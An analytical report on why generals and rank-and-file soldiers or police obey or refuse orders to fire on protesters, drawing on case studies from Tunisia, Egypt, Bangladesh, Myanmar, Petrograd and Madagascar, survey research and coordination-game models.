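Soldiers face a different choice from their generals, and this difference is central to Holger Albrecht and Dorothy Ohl's explanation. They interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria, and Albrecht summarized the results in *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* (The Washington Post, 2016). Because nobody knows at the start how an uprising will end, a top commander usually prefers the limited but certain reward of his place in the elite to the gamble of breaking with the ruler. Soldiers have less to gain from the regime, and they are the ones who shoot and get shot at, but they tend to obey as long as their commanders can watch and punish them.

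A commander's estimate of his prospects under a ruler can change during mass protests. In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar did not join the opposition in the first days of the 2011 uprising. As the protests continued, he considered how far President Saleh had already pushed him aside and how likely Saleh's son was to inherit power. His prospects if the regime survived were getting worse, and he broke with it. His men followed him, partly because he paid their salaries directly.

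Albrecht and Ohl's claim that commanders usually stay loyal seems to conflict with the 21 defections in 40 endgames. The difference is probably timing, since commanders can no longer count on the ruler's rewards once a crisis becomes an endgame. The armies in the three countries Albrecht and Ohl studied also all had patrimonial ties to the ruler, so the finding may not hold for an army without such ties, like Tunisia's.

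### Fear of trial and offers of immunity

Commanders who have tortured or killed for a ruler may expect his successors to prosecute them. Croissant and colleagues recorded whether each army in their study had a troubling human-rights record before the crisis. Of the 25 that did, 14 repressed the protesters. These 25 armies staged five of the six coups in the study.

| Army's earlier record | Repression | Loyalty shift | Coup | Total |
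|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubling | 14 | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Not troubling | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 |

Armies with a troubling record repressed protests in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for other armies. This is weak evidence of a difference, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five by a Fisher exact test. The evidence is stronger for loyalty shifts, which occurred in 24 per cent of cases where the army had a troubling record and 60 per cent of the others. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 24. Officers with bad records who abandoned a ruler staged a coup almost as often as they stood aside, possibly because a coup gives them some control over who will face trial.

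Part of the pattern may have little to do with trials. Military regimes tend to acquire bad human rights records, and their generals are defending their own government when they repress protesters. Croissant and colleagues found that armies did so in nine of the twelve endgames under such regimes.

Argentina in 1982 is an exception. Its officers had killed thousands of people in a covert "dirty war" and had good reason to fear prosecution, yet they gave up power after losing the Falklands War to Britain. They were the government, so there was no other ruler to protect them. Defeat had also divided them, and the navy and air force withdrew from the junta that June.

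Poland in 1956 is an exception in the other direction, because its army had no history of large-scale abuses but shot workers in Poznań. The defence minister was a Soviet marshal, Konstantin Rokossovsky, and another Soviet officer directed the operation. Their careers depended on Moscow, so they can't have cared much about the hope of a quiet life under a new Polish government.

If fear of trial makes commanders fight, a promise of immunity should make it easier for them to stop. In the invented example, a believable promise would raise A from 20 back to 60, and the general would again need better than even odds before defending the ruler. But the general must give up power before the other side keeps its promise. Argentina's junta granted itself an amnesty in 1983, but the elected Congress annulled it within weeks of taking office. In 1985 a court convicted five former junta members.

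Chile's officers were better protected. Barany notes that immunity for past abuses was one of the junta's main conditions for leaving power in 1990. General Augusto Pinochet also stayed on as commander of the army until 1998, so a government that broke the bargain would have had to confront him. But domestic promises cannot fully bind foreign courts, and British police arrested him in London in October 1998 on a Spanish warrant.

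In January 2019, while President Nicolás Maduro still held power, Venezuela's opposition-led National Assembly promised amnesty to officers who broke with him, but the high command stayed loyal. The opposition did not control the courts or the army, so the value of its promise depended on how likely it was to take power.

A ruler can discourage defection by drawing his commanders into crimes early, which worsens the treatment they can expect from any successor. This may be more reliable than pay, which another ruler could match.

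### Tunisia and the order to fire

Protests began in Tunisia in December 2010, after fruit seller Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in the country's poor interior. Police used live ammunition, and by mid-January the reported death toll had reached 78. The army was small, with about 27,000 land troops, and President Ben Ali had long favoured the interior ministry over it. On 13 January a video spread online in which soldiers appeared to stand between the police and protesters. More than 10,000 people gathered in central Tunis the next day, and Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia. According to Al Arabiya, participants in an overnight meeting at the interior ministry decided to bar his return, and the pilot flew home without him.

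The popular explanation is that Ben Ali ordered General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, to fire on the crowds, and that Ammar refused. Signé and Smida's *Actions of the Tunisian Army in Gafsa in 2008* dates the refusal to 12 January and reports it as fact. Sengupta's *Head of Tunisian army restrains his troops, and watches and waits*, written at the time, states more carefully that Ammar "is said to have refused". Bellin's account of Tunisia includes the refusal, and Pion-Berlin and colleagues list Tunisia among the countries where the president ordered repression.

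The story that Ammar refused to fire on protesters seems to have begun online. *Tunisia*, a profile of Ammar on JusticeInfo, describes an early January blog post by the opposition writer Yacine Ayari, headed "The man who said no". Grewal's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution* reports that Ammar called the story "a false rumor" in official testimony in April 2011. He said that nobody had ever asked him to fire on protesters. His denial deserves some weight because it undermined his reputation as a hero of the revolution.

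On 14 January, Amnesty International (2011) called on the Tunisian authorities to withdraw permission for the army and security forces to "shoot on sight" under the new state of emergency. But permission to shoot is different from an order to clear a crowd, and the evidence that Ammar received such an order is poor. Tunisia may therefore not strictly qualify as a loyalty shift, since the army may have received no order or request that it could refuse.

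Sharan Grewal writes in Good Authority that most observers think the Tunisian military under Ammar would have refused if Ben Ali had ordered it to fire on protesters. He later surveyed 72 retired senior Tunisian officers about how they would respond to such an order. Officers from the neglected interior were almost twice as likely to side with the protesters as those from the coast, and officers who wanted more political influence were also more supportive of defection. The officers were retired and answering a hypothetical question after the revolution had made the army popular, so their answers may overstate how many would have refused in 2011.

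Grewal emphasizes soldiers' origins, but Albrecht and Ohl think a soldier's place in the hierarchy explains more than his identity. Both may be partly right about Tunisia. Ammar came from the same coastal plain as Ben Ali, so regional sympathy is a weak explanation for his own conduct, though it may explain what he could expect from his troops.

The evidence better supports material interest than moral objection as the reason Tunisia's commanders did not defend Ben Ali. They had received little from him and could expect to keep their posts without him. Some may also have had moral objections, but Ben Ali probably never ordered them to fire on protesters, so we can't judge the strength of those objections from a refusal. The army did not entirely avoid bloodshed either. *Remembering January 2011 with Light on Tunisia Army Abuses* describes abuses by soldiers during the curfew, and the authorities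 later charged Ammar with homicide.

### Egypt's generals wait

Egypt's generals had more to lose than Tunisia's. The regime protected the army's large business empire, and the United States gave the army $1.3 billion a year. But the generals had been losing political influence to the internal security services. They also disliked the president's son, Gamal Mubarak, whom they saw as the likely heir. He was giving businessmen a larger share of patronage. So even if Hosni Mubarak stayed in power, the officers could expect to do less well than before.

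Mass protests began in Egypt on 25 January 2011. Three days later the crowds overwhelmed the police, and Mubarak sent in the army. By 29 January the soldiers were mainly guarding government buildings. On 31 January a military spokesman said on state television that the army would not use force against the protesters and recognized their demands as legitimate. This reassured people, and the crowds grew. When hired thugs attacked the protesters in early February, the soldiers largely stood by. On 10 February the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces met without Mubarak, and he resigned the next day.

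Egypt's generals took about two weeks to go from deploying to pushing Mubarak out, so they seem to have acted more on a forecast of whether he would survive than on a moral decision made at the start. They could watch whether the crowds thinned, and each day the crowds stayed made his survival less likely. They also had reason to protect American aid, and with protesters befriending soldiers in Cairo, they may have doubted that their troops would fire. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found only minor defections, however, so it is hard to establish that this doubt influenced them.

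Egypt's army, like Tunisia's, probably did not refuse an explicit order to fire on protesters. The defence minister, Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, said in the autumn of 2011 that nobody had asked it to. That October, when the generals were themselves governing the country, soldiers killed more than twenty demonstrators, most of them Coptic Christians, outside the state television building in Cairo. Any scruples the generals had in January did not prevent the killing of people who were protesting against them.

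### Bangladesh in August 2024

There is better evidence from Bangladesh that commanders told a ruler directly what their troops would not do. Student protests against job quotas grew in July 2024 into a movement to remove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in the crackdown. Soldiers helped enforce a curfew in July, and the government imposed another on 4 August after a day of clashes that killed about ninety people.

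That night the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, held an online meeting with his generals. Two serving officers later told Reuters that the generals decided their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Reuters also quoted an Indian official as saying that Waker then told Hasina's office his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. On 5 August huge crowds marched into Dhaka, and she fled to India by air.

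Waker was related to Hasina by marriage, and she had appointed him only weeks earlier. On Bellin's account, such ties should have made him more likely to defend her. He probably didn't partly because of what he expected his troops to do. He had addressed hundreds of officers on 3 August, and a retired brigadier general told Reuters that unease among the troops had probably put pressure on him. The generals said their soldiers would be unable to enforce the curfew, which could mean that the soldiers would refuse on moral grounds, that they lacked the practical means, or both.

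The army also had money at stake. Bangladesh is one of the largest contributors to United Nations peacekeeping, and the missions pay its soldiers well. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the BBC in March 2025 that his office had warned the army it might lose this role if it joined the repression. The army said it had received no such message directly from him, so it is unclear whether the warning influenced the decision.

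Standing aside did not protect every officer from prosecution. In October 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka jailed fifteen serving army officers pending trial on charges that included enforced disappearances under Hasina's rule.

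## Why soldiers and police in the ranks refuse to shoot

The generals in Dhaka in 2024 seem to have acted partly on a guess about what their soldiers would do. A private or constable ordered to fire can often see clearly the people he is supposed to shoot. On 27 February 2021, less than a month after Myanmar's army seized power, a police lance corporal who gave his name as Tha Peng was facing protesters in the town of Khampat. He told Reuters that his superiors ordered him to fire at them with a submachine gun, and he refused. The next day an officer phoned to ask whether he would shoot. He refused again, resigned and fled to India without his family.

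Personal accounts of refusing to shoot rarely make it possible to separate one motive from the others. A policeman may pity the protesters, fear them, resent his pay or expect the government to lose, but he is likely to emphasize pity when he later talks to a journalist.

### Reluctance to kill at close range

The sociologist Randall Collins argued in *Violence* (2008) that people find it hard to hurt someone face to face, whatever they think of that person, because of what he called confrontational tension. Most people in a violent confrontation bluster, miss or back away. Those who do harm have usually found a way around the tension, for example by attacking someone who is already helpless.

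Collins relied partly on the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed in 1947 that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical Second World War engagement. Later historians found little evidence that Marshall had collected the figures, so his estimate deserves little weight. Individual encounters fit the theory better. Ketchley's *The army and the people are one hand!*, a study of how Cairo's protesters dealt with soldiers in 2011, cites the historian Khaled Fahmy, whose group of marchers met a riot policeman with a tear-gas gun on 28 January. The policeman shouted at them not to come closer, and they shouted back at him not to shoot. He said something was wrong, lowered the gun and collapsed in tears.

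The same theory explains massacres. Collins described a "forward panic", in which tension builds for a long time and then breaks when the other side suddenly looks weak. People rush forward and do things they would normally reject. A crowd that turns and runs may therefore be in more danger than one that stands still. Reluctance to kill makes orders to shoot harder to carry out, but soldiers in Tehran in 1978 and Beijing in 1989 obeyed them.

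### Whether distance weakens refusal

If another person's presence makes soldiers and police reluctant to shoot, that reluctance should shrink with distance. Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on this in the early 1960s. He told volunteers to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the man was acting. When volunteers could hear him through a wall, 62.5 per cent went to the highest setting. The share fell to 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate.

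Milgram also tested what happened when the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone. Only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed to the end, and some lied to him about the shocks they were giving. Volunteers were more likely to obey when they were far from the victim and close to the experimenter. These were civilians in a laboratory, and some may have guessed that the shocks were fake, so the percentages don't carry over to soldiers. But the two effects help in thinking about pilots, who are far from both their victims and their commanders.

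On 21 February 2011 two Libyan air force colonels landed their Mirage jets in Malta and told officials that they had orders to bomb protesters in Benghazi. Two days later, according to a Libyan newspaper, the crew of another warplane bailed out rather than bomb the city. The pilots over Manila in 1986 had also refused. All of them knew roughly who was below, and pilots can escape in a way that infantrymen cannot. Collins, however, thought distance was one reason snipers and fighter pilots kill so many people, and other Libyan pilots bombed rebel-held towns for Muammar Gaddafi in the following weeks. The Malta landings are good evidence that distance does not remove the objection to killing, but we cannot tell from them whether pilots refuse less often than infantry, because nobody knows how many pilots received such orders.

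### Family, region and faith

Some soldiers know people in the crowd. The Los Angeles Times' *Egypt protesters tend to put faith in army* (2011) describes a Cairo protester, Ahmed, who met his cousin among the troops and asked whether the army had orders to attack. "You're family," the cousin answered. "How can we harm our family?"

Regional ties may have a similar effect even when soldiers and protesters are strangers. The Tunisian army recruits most of its men from the country's poor interior, and Sharan Grewal's survey of retired officers linked an interior background with sympathy for protesters. In Good Authority, he also describes how soldiers behaved during a protest. In May 2017 President Beji Caid Essebsi publicly asked the army to defend an oil site at Tataouine, in the south. Ten days later soldiers let protesters break in and shut down the pump. It is unclear whether the soldiers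 or their commanders made that choice, and the stakes were lower than in a protest to remove a president.

In South Korea, according to Croissant and colleagues, the military ruler Chun Doo-hwan sent troops from his home province of Kyongsang against protesters in Kwangju, in Cholla province, in May 1980. Hundreds of people died. In 1987 the protests covered every region and included much of the urban middle class, and the army did not put them down. Other circumstances had also changed by then, as Seoul was about to host the Olympic Games and the United States was pressing Chun not to use troops.

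Shared identity does not usually seem to decide whether soldiers shoot, since armies also fire on broad movements. Burma's 1988 uprising brought together people from most parts of society, and the army still killed them. Across the forty endgames, armies defected in 19 of the 34 with a diverse movement (56 per cent) and in 2 of the 6 with a narrower one (33 per cent). If diversity made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about two times in five (Fisher exact test).

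This is a poor test of whether family and regional ties restrain individual soldiers. Nearly every movement that reaches an endgame is already broad, which leaves only six cases for comparison. The measure also describes the movement and the army as a whole, while a soldier reacts to the people in front of him. A ruler can choose a unit with few ties to those people.

### Conscription

A conscript army should have closer ties to the crowd than a professional one, since it takes men from ordinary families and soon sends them home. Yassine Ayari, the Tunisian blogger whose post helped start the story of General Ammar's refusal, expected the army to stay out for this reason. He said the soldiers were ordinary people "whom the raffle chose" and that repression was not their daily life.

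In *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Cebul and Grewal (2022) describe an online experiment during Algeria's 2019 protests in which they reminded some participants that the army consists largely of conscripts. These participants then expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. The participants thought that officers might want to defend the regime but that conscripts would resist an order to shoot. Across many countries from 1945 to 2013, conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year. It was also associated with larger protests, more defections and more success.

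*Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson 2025) examined single days of protest and reached a different result. Margulies and Johnson identified more than 36,000 protest events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 and recorded whether soldiers appeared and what they did. They found no evidence that conscription made violence by soldiers less likely. Countries with conscription were more likely to send soldiers against protests, the opposite of what one would expect if rulers distrusted their conscripts. There was only weak evidence that soldiers are less violent when a larger share of the population serves in the military.

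The two studies can both be right. Most days of protest do not put the regime's survival at stake, and a country with conscription can still send professional soldiers against protesters. Conscription may also work mainly through the protesters' expectations. If people think the soldiers won't shoot, more of them come out, and soldiers find it harder to shoot at a larger crowd. Conscription could then lead to more defections even if conscripts were no more reluctant to shoot than volunteers. The evidence that people expect conscripts to refuse is stronger than the evidence that conscripts do refuse.

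Conscripts with grievances do not always refuse to act against protesters. Egypt's riot police were also poorly paid and badly treated conscripts, and thousands in the force rioted in 1986 over a rumour that the government would lengthen their service. Yet in January 2011 the riot police fought protesters for days.

### What Algerian soldiers expected

Researchers seldom get to question soldiers during an uprising. For *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, Grewal (2023) recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements between April 2019 and February 2020, while the protests continued. Of the 18,744 Algerians who completed his questionnaire, 3,993 said they had served in the military. To catch impostors, he asked whether a sergeant outranks a corporal, and he removed people whose answers were inconsistent, such as those too young for their claimed rank. That left 2,235 people,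 of whom about a third were on active duty and only 70 were senior officers.

Military respondents to an Algerian survey were asked whether the military would agree or refuse if ordered to repress the protesters. Some 73.5 per cent expected refusal and 10.5 per cent expected obedience. In addition, 71 per cent agreed that soldiers would not fire on their countrymen even if officers wished to preserve the system. Respondents were not asked what they would do themselves, partly because an honest answer could be dangerous and partly because soldiers base their own choice on what they expect from others. Brookings' *Algeria's Uprising* (2019) also found that soldiers and junior officers largely shared the protesters' demands, while senior officers were more resistant. It reports on 1,700 military respondents and probably draws on an early part of the same survey.

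Grewal also ran an experiment with 1,659 of the respondents. He randomly divided them into five groups and briefly reminded four of the groups of a fact about the protests before asking the main question. The table shows those results and two non-experimental comparisons.

| What Grewal compared | Effect on expecting the military to refuse | Experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the chant "the army and the people are brothers", conscripts | About 10 points higher | Yes |
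| The same reminder, volunteers | About 8 points lower | Yes |
| Reminder that the opposition wanted democratic control of the army | Lower among officers, no change among soldiers | Yes |
| Reminder that Russia, the main arms supplier, backed the regime | About 7 points lower | Yes |
| Reminder that the United Nations supported the protests | No effect | Yes |
| Saw the protests as wholly nonviolent | About 10 points higher; about 35 among senior officers | No |
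| Opposed the army's coup of 1992, which led to civil war | About 5 points higher | No |

The reminder moved only conscripts, although conscripts who did not see it were no more likely than volunteers to expect refusal. Brookings' *Why Algeria's army abandoned Bouteflika* puts the share of conscripts in the army at nearly 70 per cent, so a message that moved only them could still reach most of the army. Grewal suggests that the chant made conscripts think of what they had in common with the crowd, while volunteers thought of the differences. But if the groups resembled the sample as a whole, each contained only about 110 conscripts, so the estimated effect on conscripts is imprecise.

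The survey also has larger limits. People without internet access could not take part, and Grewal thinks that excluding the poorest conscripts in this way may have hidden an effect of conscription. The army never received a public order to fire, so nobody can compare the soldiers' answers with what they would have done.

### Befriending soldiers in Cairo

Protesters in Tahrir Square first made friendly gestures to soldiers as a way to stop a fight. When tanks and armoured carriers drove into the square on the night of 28 January 2011, many protesters believed they had come to resupply the riot police. Some threw stones, set vehicles alight with petrol and beat the soldiers who climbed out. Other protesters then crowded round the parked tanks and chanted that the army and the people were one hand. A participant told Ketchley that they chanted this at first to avoid violence, not to welcome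 the army.

Over the next two weeks protesters shared food with soldiers, hugged them, posed for photographs with them and painted slogans against Mubarak on their vehicles. From about 5 February people slept in the tanks' tracks, fearing that the tanks would leave before an attack by Mubarak's supporters. Drivers could not move their tanks without crushing someone. Ketchley argues that this close contact also made it harder for soldiers to see the crowd as an enemy. By 6 February, in Ketchley's judgement, the army had effectively lost control of these vehicles and their crews, and commanders sent military police to restore discipline.

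He could not interview the soldiers who had been in the square, so he relied on video, newspapers and protesters' memories. These sources show what the crowd did more clearly than how it affected the soldiers' thinking. When hired attackers approached on 2 February, Captain Maged Boules fired his pistol in the air to stop them, but soldiers elsewhere refused to intervene.

Commanders can prevent this kind of contact. The riot police had tear gas and shotguns and mostly kept the crowd at a distance, which left few chances to talk. On 9 March, with Mubarak gone and the generals in power, protesters linked arms in the square and chanted the same slogan at an approaching column. Military police kept the soldiers moving at a run, and the column tore down the camp. After the French revolution of 1848, officers went further and ordered their men to shoot anyone who came up to fraternize.

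### Whether nonviolence makes refusal more likely

Advocates of nonviolence argue that a peaceful crowd gives soldiers no excuse to shoot, while a violent one frightens them and lets senior officers call the protesters criminals. Grewal's survey seems to support this, but about 85 per cent of respondents called the protests completely nonviolent and almost all the rest said mostly nonviolent. If senior officers answered in the same proportions, the 35-point effect among them depends on about ten people. Cause could also run the other way, since officers who already sympathize with protesters are more likely to describe them as peaceful.

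Dahl and colleagues describe the evidence from many campaigns that nonviolence increases defection as "limited and mixed". Nonviolent campaigns saw more large-scale defections than violent ones, but the difference disappeared in measures that counted defections of any size. Nonviolence may therefore do more to make large defections possible than to prompt the first refusal.

Several of the crowds that won soldiers over had used violence. Tunisian protesters attacked police and ruling-party offices in 2011, and Cairo's protesters fought the riot police for hours before they embraced soldiers. Both groups hated the police but hoped to win over the soldiers. So a soldier may care less about whether a crowd is peaceful in general than about whether it threatens him.

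### Pay, exhaustion and fear

Soldiers with nothing to gain from a ruler have less reason to kill for him, but that alone rarely makes them refuse. In *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, Nepstad (2013) compared Egypt, Bahrain and Syria and concluded that troops without economic or political benefits are more likely to defect. She added that even the most deprived troops are unlikely to defect if they think the state can withstand the uprising. That would help explain why Egypt's badly paid riot police obeyed at first. Troops judge the state's chances partly by foreign reactions, such as whether other countries back the opposition or send troops to help the ruler.

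Exhaustion and fear seem to have stopped many of the police on 28 January more than sympathy did. Crowds in central Cairo cut off about twenty police who had run out of ammunition, embraced them, chanted that the men were poor people following orders, and escorted them to safety. By evening the force had withdrawn from much of the city. An observer could not have told from the empty streets how many police had refused orders and how many had been overpowered.

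Fear of the crowd can also make men shoot, particularly if they have no way to retreat. Fear of being punished later for shooting is just as unpredictable in its effect. Even low-ranking men can be convicted, as a former East German border guard was in Berlin in 1992 for killing a man at the Wall. But punishment for refusing to shoot usually comes sooner. In Belarus in September 2020, opponents of Alexander Lukashenko published the names of more than a thousand police officers, and the police continued to obey. Even a ruler's fall may not protect a soldier who turned against him early. Major Ahmad Shuman appeared in Tahrir Square in uniform to call for Mubarak's dismissal. After Mubarak fell, a military court sentenced Shuman to six years in prison.

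### Petrograd, Antananarivo and Myanmar

In February 1917 (Julian calendar), strikes and bread protests filled Petrograd, the Russian capital. From army headquarters hundreds of kilometres away, Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison to end the disorder. On 26 February a training detachment of the Volynsky Regiment fired into a crowd on Znamenskaya Square and killed about forty people. That night the men talked in their barracks and agreed not to shoot again. In the morning, led by Sergeant Timofei Kirpichnikov, they defied their captain, who was shot dead. They then marched to neighbouring regiments. By evening more than 60,000 soldiers had joined the revolt, and Nicholas abdicated on 2 March.

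Most of the causes of refusal were present in Petrograd. The garrison consisted largely of recent conscripts and recovering wounded in overcrowded barracks, and many dreaded being sent to the front. Women from the bread queues appealed to them directly. Yet the same men had obeyed orders to shoot on the 26th, when these causes were already present. By that night, they had also killed people and expected to have to do it again the next day.

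In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025. The United Nations reported at least 22 deaths, some from shots fired by the security forces. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, made a video urging other troops to refuse orders to shoot. They then escorted protesters into the centre of Antananarivo, the capital. The CAPSAT soldiers briefly exchanged fire with gendarmes, but most of the security forces declined to fight them. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power on 14 October. The unit had also helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, so its officers knew a mutiny could succeed.

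Myanmar's army lost far more men, but the generals still kept the capital and the largest cities. The researcher Ye Myo Hein estimated in 2023 that the army had lost at least 21,000 people to death, injury, desertion and defection since the coup, leaving it with about 150,000.

| | Petrograd 1917 | Madagascar 2025 | Myanmar since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who broke away | Whole units | One unit, then others | Mostly individuals and small groups |
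| Where they went | Into the streets of the capital | Into the centre of the capital | Abroad or to areas held by armed opponents |
| What loyal forces did | Few fought the mutineers | Fought briefly, then gave way | Continued to fight |
| Result | The monarchy fell | The government fell | The generals stayed in power |

These outcomes depended on whether those who refused stayed together and armed near the seat of government, not on how many refused. Kirpichnikov's men and the CAPSAT soldiers did, so loyal commanders had to fight them at once or give in, and other soldiers could see that the commanders had not fought. When Tha Peng left Khampat, his commanders lost one policeman and faced no armed unit. People who left as he did also tended to be those least willing to shoot, so each departure left a more obedient force.

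Myanmar's generals had other advantages. They govern from Naypyidaw, a purpose-built capital more than 300 kilometres from the crowds of Yangon. Many soldiers' families live in military compounds, where the army can hold them responsible if a soldier deserts. No senior commander broke with the junta, so soldiers had no one to lead them in defecting as a group. Grewal notes that protesters won over some soldiers, but he thinks the threat to the military's interests led most of the force to repress the protests. By the middle of 2021 many of the junta's opponents had taken up arms, so soldiers who might have refused to shoot students were now under fire themselves. In 2024 the generals began conscripting people to replace their losses.

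## Why refusal spreads or stays isolated

A soldier who does not want to shoot still has to guess what the other soldiers will do. If he refuses and the rest obey, the ruler survives and can punish him, but if he obeys and the rest refuse, the next government may put him on trial. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

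Dragu and Lupu, in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, argue that repression can become a coordination game once dissent has grown powerful. One riot squad is enough to disperse a few hundred students, so a policeman who stays out of it can be fairly sure that the operation will succeed without him and that his superiors will punish him. If half a million people protest, the ruler may need most of his forces, and each enforcer has to consider whether the others will turn up.

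Dragu and Lupu predict that leaders who expect their security forces to disobey are less likely to order repression. They call this restraint the "logic of expectations" and distinguish it from the fear of sanctions and from moral norms. They think it has the most potential in anocracies, regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features.

### A worked example

In this example, invented for this report, an enforcer expects repression to succeed with probability p. If he obeys and it succeeds, he earns a reward b. If he obeys and it fails, he loses L, perhaps through a prison sentence. Either way, obeying causes him moral distress m, from pity, family ties or faith. If he refuses, he suffers a penalty P when repression succeeds and nothing when it fails.

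| | Repression succeeds | Repression fails |
|---|---|---|
| He obeys | b − m | −L − m |
| He refuses | −P | 0 |

On average, obeying is worth pb − (1 − p)L − m to him, and refusing is worth −pP. He therefore obeys when

p ≥ (L + m) / (b + L + P).

Let b = 1, P = 4 and L = 5. An enforcer with no moral objection (m = 0) obeys if he thinks repression has at least a 0.5 chance of success. One with a moral cost of 2 needs a chance of at least 0.7, so he still obeys a ruler who looks safe. An enforcer who is certain that repression will succeed refuses only if m is greater than b + P, which is 5 here.

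Harsher punishment has the opposite effect. If the ruler raises P from 4 to 14, the two thresholds halve, to 0.25 and 0.35. But the enforcer suffers the penalty only if the ruler survives, so no penalty, however large, gives him a reason to obey a ruler he is sure will fall.

The probability p depends on what the other enforcers do. Let q, the required share, be the part of the ruler's total coercive capacity that he must use for repression to succeed, and suppose that q is 0.6. If the enforcers all expect nearly everyone to obey, each puts p close to 1 and obeys, and repression succeeds. If they all expect fewer than 60 per cent to obey, each puts p close to 0 and refuses, and repression fails, as they expected. Either general obedience or general refusal can therefore sustain itself among the same men, with the same pay and consciences. This is true whether m is 0 or 2, so even an army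 without scruples could refuse.

Real forces contain people with different scruples. Suppose the ruler has 100 equal units, and none of them knows how the others feel. The moral objection to obeying is 6 in 20 units, 2 in 25 units and 0 in the remaining 55. The first 20 refuse whatever happens, but the ruler needs only 60. If the other 80 put the chance of success at 0.75, they all obey and the crackdown works. Suppose instead that news lowers their estimate to 0.65. The 25 units with a moral objection of 2 refuse, which leaves 55, and the crackdown fails. When the 55 see it failing, their estimate drops below 0.5 and they refuse too, so a small change in expectations has led 80 more units to refuse.

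If the ruler had needed only half of his force, the 55 units that still obeyed would have kept him in power despite the loss of the other 45, and the 25 that changed their minds would have regretted it. The share of the force he needs therefore matters as much as the number of refusals. A ruler is less vulnerable to such changes of mind when some of his force comes from a source that doesn't guess what others will do, such as machines.

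### Models with many people guessing at once

In the example, the enforcers all share one estimate of p. Tyson and Smith (2018), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, let people hold different estimates. They model two large groups: opponents, who can rebel or stay at home, and adherents, who can support the regime or desert it. Adherents are regime supporters in general, so the model covers officials and businessmen as well as soldiers. The regime survives if

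w(θ, λ) + λE > R.

Here R is the share of opponents who rebel, E is the share of adherents who support the regime, and λ measures how much adherents matter relative to opponents. The regime's strength without its adherents is w, which rises with underlying conditions θ, such as the state of the economy. Nobody knows θ exactly. Everyone sees the same public signal about it, and each person also sees a private one.

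Economists call this kind of model a global game. In equilibrium, each person follows a cutoff rule. An adherent supports the regime if he thinks its probability of survival is above a threshold that depends on his payoffs. Putting the payoffs from the worked example into Tyson and Smith's formula for that threshold again gives (L + m) / (b + L + P). Tyson and Smith assume that every adherent prefers to support the regime if it is going to survive, so their model leaves out people who would refuse regardless.

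In this model, beliefs about the regime's strength are partly self-fulfilling. If adherents believe the regime would fall under a wide range of conditions, fewer of them support it, which weakens it.

Public news also has more influence than the information in it justifies. Suppose officers know from their own reports that the ruler's position is sound, and then state television goes off the air for an hour. Even if they know that a transmitter broke, they also know that the crowd saw the blank screen and may grow bolder, and they have to take that into account. Tyson and Smith find that the two groups' cutoffs move by the same amount in response to a public signal, even if one group has much better private information. A ruler therefore has to convince his opponents too, because private briefings alone won't keep his supporters loyal.

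The model also helps explain why a regime's fall can surprise well-informed observers. More precise public information makes outcomes easier to predict only up to a point. Beyond that point, people can coordinate so closely on what everyone knows that the regime could either survive or collapse under the same conditions.

*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) studies a different link, between protesters and elites considering a coup. In their model, the two groups affect each other only through information. According to The Journalist's Resource, a research digest based at Harvard, would-be plotters learn from a protest how well the leadership could withstand a coup, and because the protest is public, they can also better predict what other elites will do. This second effect leads them to "overreact" to protests, responding more strongly than the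 information alone would warrant.

Casper and Tyson predict that protests are more useful to plotters where the media are free, and their data on protests and coups support this. They suggest that tight control of the media protected Muammar Gaddafi from a coup in 2011, though large numbers of his soldiers still changed sides. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* adds that well-informed citizens may protest to bring back a ruler whom plotters have removed. Free media could therefore discourage some coups.

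It is unclear how closely real people behave like the players in global games. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fit such a model to data on coups but note that laboratory experiments have given its predictions only limited support. Some experiments found that behaviour was better explained by simpler rules, in which people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. The models are probably more reliable for identifying what affects an enforcer's decision than for predicting the exact point at which an army will stop obeying.

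### What changes expectations

A growing crowd makes an enforcer less confident that a crackdown will succeed, because containing it requires a larger share of the ruler's forces and each soldier becomes less sure that the others will fire. In Leipzig in October 1989, for example, the number of marchers put the success of any crackdown in doubt. A large crowd is also hard to fake. Barberà and Jackson (2016) argue that protests show how many people are willing to act because taking part requires effort or risk, while messages on social media may not show this because they require so little of either.

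Protesters are also safer in large numbers. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) presents a model in which punishment stops deterring people once a protest is large enough. The government has reason to delay its crackdown while the threat still works. If people can't see exactly how big the protest is, the government may wait longer to keep them uncertain, and may end up waiting too long. The model is about protesters, but soldiers probably gain safety from numbers in a similar way.

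Refusal can spread only if other enforcers learn of it. An enforcer who shirks behind an excuse, as the officer in Manila did in 1986, may also fool other units along with his commander. The soldiers in Madagascar who filmed themselves in 2025 urging other troops not to shoot took a much greater risk, but they gave every other unit a clear appeal to respond to.

A broadcast also helps because each listener knows the others have heard it. When an Egyptian army spokesman announced on television in January 2011 that the army would not use force, a conscript in Cairo learned what his generals intended and knew that the crowd in front of him had learned it too. He had less reason to fear that the men beside him would act alone.

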